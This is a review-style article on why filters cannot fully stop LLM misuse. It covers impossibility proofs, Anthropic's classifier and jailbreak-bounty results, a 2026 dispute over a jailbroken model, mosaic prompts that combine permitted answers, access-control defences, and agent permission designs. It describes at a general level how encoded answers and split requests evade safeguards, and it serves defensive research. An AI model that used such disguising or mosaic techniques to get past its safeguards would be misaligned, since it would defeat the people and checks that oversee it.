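The premise about instruction following was doubtful in 2023, when Papyan and his co-authors noted that language models often made arithmetic mistakes. They expected tools such as code interpreters to solve this problem. They gave one example, in which GPT-4-turbo produced unsafe answers in encrypted form that other models did not recognise as harmful. Later tests show that disguise can make a model less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions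 and found that its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguising technique and to 32.3% under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less, and stronger models may also lose less accuracy.

The most important premise is that the filter receives only the output. The model normally learns the code from the prompt, so a filter that reads the prompt has access to the same instructions. The authors concede that their strict result does not cover such filters. They reply that the problem would still be undecidable, because it is impossible in general to work out what a set of instructions will do without carrying them out, and that users could still split a forbidden request into several permitted ones. But a filter can refuse any request to answer in code without working out what the code does, although this would also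 block some harmless puzzles.

### Filters that also read the prompt

A later cryptography paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), gives a stronger version of the argument based on time-lock puzzles. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a set amount of computation that extra processors cannot speed up. The results assume that such puzzles exist, and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist too. Cryptographers widely accept both assumptions, though nobody has proved them.

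The first theorem concerns filters on prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The second theorem concerns filters on outputs. For any model, there is another with a similar running time, and a measure of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones. This holds even if the filter also has access to the prompt and runs for longer than the model. A third theorem extends the result to filters that rewrite prompts, if there are watermarks that survive the rewriting.

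Ball and colleagues explain that a time-lock puzzle, unlike the code in the earlier argument by Glukhov and his co-authors, doesn't require the user and the model to share a secret. Anyone willing to do the computation can recover the hidden content. The content also fits inside a single innocent-looking text, so a filter that looks for suspicious formatting would miss it.

These results cover prompt filters, which the 2024 paper had left open, but only for specially designed models. The theorems state that a model exists for which filtering fails, and do not show that it fails for Claude or Gemini. The authors call their model's behaviour "stylized" but argue that a regulator without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model. That is a good reason for regulators to want such access, but it is less of a problem for a company filtering its own model. The paper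 also concludes that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, which goes beyond the theorems. For outputs, the second theorem implies that even a filter with somewhat more computing power than the model could fail in the worst case.

### The record of deployed filters

The best public measurements of working filters come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models to recognise content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training examples came from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the "constitution". One classifier checked the prompt, and another scored the answer token by token and could stop it midway. The researchers also trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, a kind of defence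 that the 2024 impossibility result does not cover.

They invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to work, but only because an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

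That version refused too many harmless requests for practical use. A later version blocked over 95% of attempted jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

Further attacks exposed the weakness expected from the code argument. Attackers got the model to disguise its answers, sometimes so well that the answers made no sense without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they added a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to the larger classifier.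 The table counts attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attack queries | Successful attacks | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

With so few successes, chance could explain the difference between the first two rows. Universal attacks on the older system took 27 hours to find on average, and the only one on the exchange classifier took 100.

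The final system adds linear probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal calculations, so it falls outside both the 2024 definition of censorship and the theorems about external filters. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. If the first generation's 23.7% overhead is a fair starting point, that implies an overhead of roughly 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak.

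These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems, which concern whether a filter can fail at all. The tests measure only how often it failed against particular people asking particular questions. A provider can't treat a rate of nine per million like the failure rate of a machine part, because attackers search for weak points and can reuse or share a method that works. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The filters have made attacks much harder, which is valuable, but they don't guarantee protection against a determined expert.

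### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the difference between a guarantee and a low failure rate became a government policy issue. On June 9, Anthropic released a new model as Claude Fable 5, which had extensive filters and was for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer filters for selected partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's filters and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

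According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it was given a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department that evening barred Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

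Officials later set conditions for Fable's return. According to Zhang Yaqi's *白宫向Anthropic摊牌* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic had to fix the flaw, stop arguing that the government had exaggerated it, keep testing all its leading models for jailbreaks, and report what it found. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that no company could meet such a demand, because the problem lies in generative AI as a whole. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the issue "should be easily resolved", according to the privacy association IAPP.

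They were in effect judging two different demands. One was for a model that nobody can ever jailbreak, which no known method can produce, as Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The other was for a model that blocks one known technique, which is ordinary engineering. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The reports do not show that officials ever formally required a model with no jailbreaks.

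Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the repair, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". Rice's theorem leaves this option open, since a filter can still reject whatever it cannot verify. Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

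Better classifiers would not settle every case. Security professionals break into systems to test them, and their requests can look exactly like a criminal's. Anthropic writes that whether this kind of work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It therefore intends to block such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

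## Misuse spread over many requests, and the security remedy

Even if a filter judged every answer correctly, a user could still combine several permitted answers into something forbidden. Papyan and his four co-authors call the separate requests used this way "mosaic prompts". As a remedy, they propose methods from computer security, above all access control, which sets rules on who or what may read, write or use each part of a system.

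### Combining permitted answers

Suppose a company's assistant may give out payroll totals but not individual salaries. A user asks for the payroll total for a ten-person team, which is $700,000. In a separate conversation, the user asks for the total without the team's manager, which is $620,000. Both answers follow the rules, but subtracting the second from the first gives the manager's salary, $80,000.

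Glukhov and colleagues describe a mosaic as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where w is the forbidden whole, e₁ to eₙ are the permitted parts, and S is the structure that combines them. Here S is subtraction, plus the knowledge that the two totals differ by one person. The formula rests on compositionality, a principle from the philosophy of language: the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and how they fit together.

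A filter that reads both the prompt and the answer will find nothing wrong with either request, because each is harmless alone. To catch the misuse, it would need to see all the requests together, but a user can spread them over several conversations, accounts or companies' models. The paper notes that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fiction, where several robots each take a step that looks innocent and together poison someone.

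Every text is trivially a mosaic of letters, which a useful model must be free to print. Glukhov and his co-authors concede that this is no threat. The user learns nothing from the letters, because putting them in the right order requires already knowing the forbidden text. A mosaic helps only someone who knows the structure S and which permitted questions to ask, but not the answers. In the 2023 version, they suggest that a user might learn the structure from the model itself, though a filter could then examine that request too. In both versions, they conclude that the practical risk must be assessed case by case.

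The authors also describe an extreme case in which a filter permits only two answers. These can stand for 0 and 1, so a long enough series can spell out any text. In principle, then, an output filter is safe only if it always returns the same answer. In practice, at eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, and the user would have to get the instructions for the code past any filter on prompts. Ordinary mosaics need no code and far fewer requests, so they are the more serious problem.

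### Approved templates

Appendices to both versions of the paper propose two defences that work together. The first replaces free text with a short list of approved templates, which are sentences with blanks to fill in. In the paper's example of an email assistant, a language model matches whatever the user asks for to the closest template, such as one for scheduling a meeting with a given person at a given time. Ordinary software can then fill in the blanks. A second list of templates covers incoming mail, so the user sees a standard summary instead of the sender's own words.

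Because the list is short, a provider can check every template in advance, including its effect on other programs. This check covers only the fixed wording, so a blank could still carry harmful text. The 2024 version adds that blanks should accept only approved values. Templates also make coded answers unlikely to get through, since the coded text would have to match an approved sentence by chance. But users who can write their prompts freely could still give each template a secret meaning, as with the two permitted answers above, so a provider needs templates for prompts too.

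Limiting a model's outputs to an approved list makes it less useful, because most harmless sentences are not on the list. If prompts also come from a list, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the provider could replace the model with a lookup table. Checking templates one by one also doesn't rule out mosaics. With 20 templates, a full guarantee would require checking all 3.2 million possible sequences of five.

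### Security levels

The second defence gives every user, model, tool and file a security level. It adapts two classic designs: the Bell-LaPadula model of 1973, which keeps secrets from people without clearance, and the Biba model of 1977, which keeps untrusted sources from corrupting trusted data. Glukhov and colleagues mainly follow Biba. Three rules do most of the work:

- A tool, such as a program that sends email, obeys only users and models at its own level or higher.
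- Users, models and tools may read data only from their own level or higher.
- They may change data only at their own level or lower.

An assistant that sends mail for its user works at a high level. An email from a stranger is low-level data, so the assistant cannot read it. Language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, and this restriction keeps an instruction hidden in the email from reaching a model that could act on it. A separate low-level model can read the email but cannot control the mail program.

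On their own, these rules would also stop the user from receiving a summary of the email, which would make the assistant nearly useless. Templates provide an exception by letting the low-level model pick an approved summary, and only that summary passes upwards.

The authors show that their rules reduce to Biba's and so guarantee that information flows only downwards, and that untrusted text cannot alter trusted data or operate trusted tools. The guarantee depends on the provider assigning the levels correctly. The appendices describe a formal design and report no tests of it.

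This design stops outsiders from hijacking a user's assistant, which is a different danger from mosaic prompting. A user with access to payroll totals can still subtract one from another. The authors note that reversing the rules can protect secrets, but this would help here only if the company classified the totals themselves as secret. They admit that mosaic prompting "could remain challenging to defend against".

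### How the conclusion changed

In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues concluded that censorship "should not be viewed as an ML problem" and that researchers should treat it as a security problem. They acknowledged that machine learning can make attacks harder.

The 2024 version keeps the proofs and both defences, but its conclusions are more cautious. Glukhov and colleagues now call for new definitions of censorship and describe their templates as an initial attempt. They advise developers to identify the settings where a guarantee is essential, to work out limits on what attackers can do, and to be open about how defences work instead of relying on secrecy. They also write that it is unclear whether AI safety researchers want guarantees or will accept tests showing that a system is safe enough.

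The later conclusion is better supported. An imperfect classifier can still be useful, and the proposed defence itself uses a language model to choose the template. In *A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?*, a summary for general readers, Shumailov (2023) made the point that harm may depend more on what a person intends than on what a text contains. That point has held up better than the choice between machine learning and computer security.

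### Measuring what a user learns

If harm depends on what a user does with many answers, a provider needs a way to measure their combined effect. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents one based on the difference between two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to force a particular forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary tries to reach a forbidden conclusion, and succeeds to the extent that all the answers together make it more certain.

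Let p₀ be the attacker's confidence in the correct forbidden answer beforehand, and p₁ the confidence afterwards. The leak is

p₁ log(p₁/p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the confidence has grown, and the factor p₁ gives more weight to conclusions the attacker can rely on. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 and going from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold increases, but with natural logarithms the first counts as a leak of about 1.98 and the second as about 0.02. Confidence in a wrong answer does not count as a leak, although it would serve an honest user badly.

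In the payroll example, suppose a colleague thinks the manager's salary is equally likely to be in any of ten bands. Their confidence in the right band starts at 0.1, and either total alone barely changes it. The two totals together raise it to 1, a leak of about 2.3.

In an automated test on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, splitting up the questions generally extracted more information than a standard jailbreaking method and set off fewer filters.

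### The cost of limiting leaks

The authors propose refusing at random to keep the expected leak below a chosen limit. The probability of returning an answer is the limit divided by the worst-case leak, capped at 1. If the worst-case leak is 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, the system returns the model's answer one time in ten. Honest users are refused just as often, because the mechanism does not distinguish between users, so the model is a tenth as useful to them.

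Repeated requests make this worse. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leak over k requests is at most k times the limit for one request, plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. Even if that term is zero, keeping the total over ten requests to 0.05 means limiting each one to 0.005, and the model then answers one time in a hundred.

The extra term is not zero for payroll totals, because both totals include the same nine other salaries. Each total reveals almost nothing alone, so combining them causes nearly all of the leak. A limit on single answers protects against this mosaic only if its worst case includes users who already know one of the totals, and by that standard almost any total is dangerous.

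Calculating a worst case for a real model would also mean considering every possible question and many states of prior knowledge. A provider could restrict random refusals to sensitive subjects, but would then need a filter to recognise those subjects. The paper proves a more general bound, which applies to any mechanism that enforces such a limit. Honest users can lose most when the information they want overlaps with what an attacker wants, as it might for a vaccine researcher.

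The model for this approach is differential privacy. Organisations once tried to make data anonymous by deleting names, but researchers could still identify people from unusual combinations of details. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006, instead adds controlled noise so that no one person's data has much effect on the result. This works well when the useful fact is about a large group and the secret is about an individual. Noise big enough to hide an $80,000 salary hardly matters in a payroll of $70 million. Language models often lack this separation because the same fact may help both a researcher and an attacker. The comparison is therefore more useful for explaining why checks on single answers fail than for suggesting that an equally good solution exists.

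### Reception and verified users

Few published works dispute the censorship papers directly. The clearest objections come from the authors themselves, who note that the results concern worst cases and that real attackers may lack the necessary knowledge. Other researchers have extended the argument, as Ball and colleagues did with time-lock puzzles, or accepted mosaic prompts as a real threat and looked for a remedy.

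Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, cites both the 2023 paper and the 2024 sequel, and proposes asking users for credentials before answering questions that could serve good or bad ends. A classifier would assign each answer to a category, and the system would check whether the user has the right credential, such as proof of identity or a biosafety certificate. Unverified users could no longer get around the restrictions by splitting up a request, because the system would also withhold the sensitive parts.

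Access control is a clear gain for questions that models already refuse, because verified professionals get answers and nobody else loses anything, but it adds a burden for users asking questions that models now answer freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that a basic identity check costs less than $2 per user. He acknowledges that the records would create a surveillance risk, that some countries do not issue the necessary certificates, and that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that honest users need. His proposal is untested, and it would reduce the burden on filters without replacing them, since a classifier must still judge what an answer is about.

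*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, a 2026 paper, gives a theoretical reason for wanting credentials. A safeguard must decide whether to answer before anyone can see how the user will apply the answer, and an attacker can copy an honest user's wording and conversation history. If the two look identical, a system that answers the honest user 90% of the time must also answer the attacker 90% of the time. The paper concludes that useful capability, reliable safety and open access cannot all coexist. Credentials reduce the risk if they are hard to copy and predict what people will actually do, but eliminating it takes a stronger condition, because a professional with a valid certificate can still have bad intentions.

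Companies have begun to restrict access in this way. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations for securing their software. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites both OpenAI and Anthropic for reserving some capabilities for authorised users. Vetting is limited by what a company can establish about its users. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could not tell which users of Claude Fable 5 were foreign nationals.

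### Users with several models

Restricting the strongest models leaves many capable ones open to anyone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested how much such models help people with little biology experience in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several companies' models. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it overstates the increase in accuracy. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

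The study used models from 2025 and did not test whether people split forbidden requests into permitted ones. It covered only work on a computer, so it does not show that the participants could have carried out anything in a laboratory. In one task, both groups received the most important research paper at the start, and the models brought no measurable benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed the need to search for the information, which models might have helped with.

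The results are still relevant to access control, because participants could compare answers across companies. The 2023 censorship paper recommends monitoring users alongside access controls, and a provider that reviews all of a customer's requests might notice the two payroll questions. Verifying identities would make it harder to avoid detection by opening new accounts. But one company's records would not include what the same person asked another company's model. To close that gap, companies would have to share information about their customers, which would reduce privacy further.

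### Limiting what an agent can do

Access control has a clearer role with agents, which are models that use tools to act on a user's behalf, because the provider can limit their actions as well as their words. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent does, including which tools it calls and with what arguments. The design must keep data secure without relying on the model to resist manipulation, as long as the attacker cannot break into the server or forge credentials.

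*aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps permission rules in a database that the agent has no credentials to access, so a manipulated agent cannot give itself new permissions. If a web page tells an agent to transfer money and the agent's user has no right to do so, the transfer fails. CaMeL, a 2025 design by a group that includes Shumailov, plans an agent's steps from the user's request before the agent reads outside text, so that the text cannot add steps. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) report that their system detected every attack in tests covering six categories, with no false alarms. They used their own set of representative attacks, and Rajagopalan works for a company in this field, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would handle attackers who adapt to it.

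These designs support the 2023 paper's claim that security methods can succeed where judging text fails, but they do so by changing the goal to limiting an agent's actions. A company can list the actions it allows, unlike the thoughts a reader may form from the agent's answers. A permitted tool can still be misused, and the threats considered in *aiAuthZ* include an attacker who sends out private data through a web tool that the user is allowed to use.

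### Open-weight models

Every form of access control discussed so far needs a gatekeeper. An open-weight model has none, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone can run the model on their own computer, without filters or identity checks. El Feghali and colleagues say that controlled access through a company's servers is fundamentally incompatible with releasing a model this way.

They propose building the lock into the weights. A secret key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of them, and the rearranged model has abilities that the public version lacks. Developers have to train the model from the start to work in both arrangements, since rearranging the weights of an ordinary model would ruin it. In one test, the rearranged model recalled all 400 invented facts from its private training, while the public version recalled none.

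The researchers tried this only on models with 180 million and 650 million weights, which are far too small to have the dangerous abilities the method is meant to lock away. They tested it on harmless abilities instead, such as learning Spanish. The key is much smaller than the weights it rearranges, so it is easy to distribute to authorised users and easy for one of them to leak. After a leak, the developer could not revoke the key for copies of the model already downloaded.
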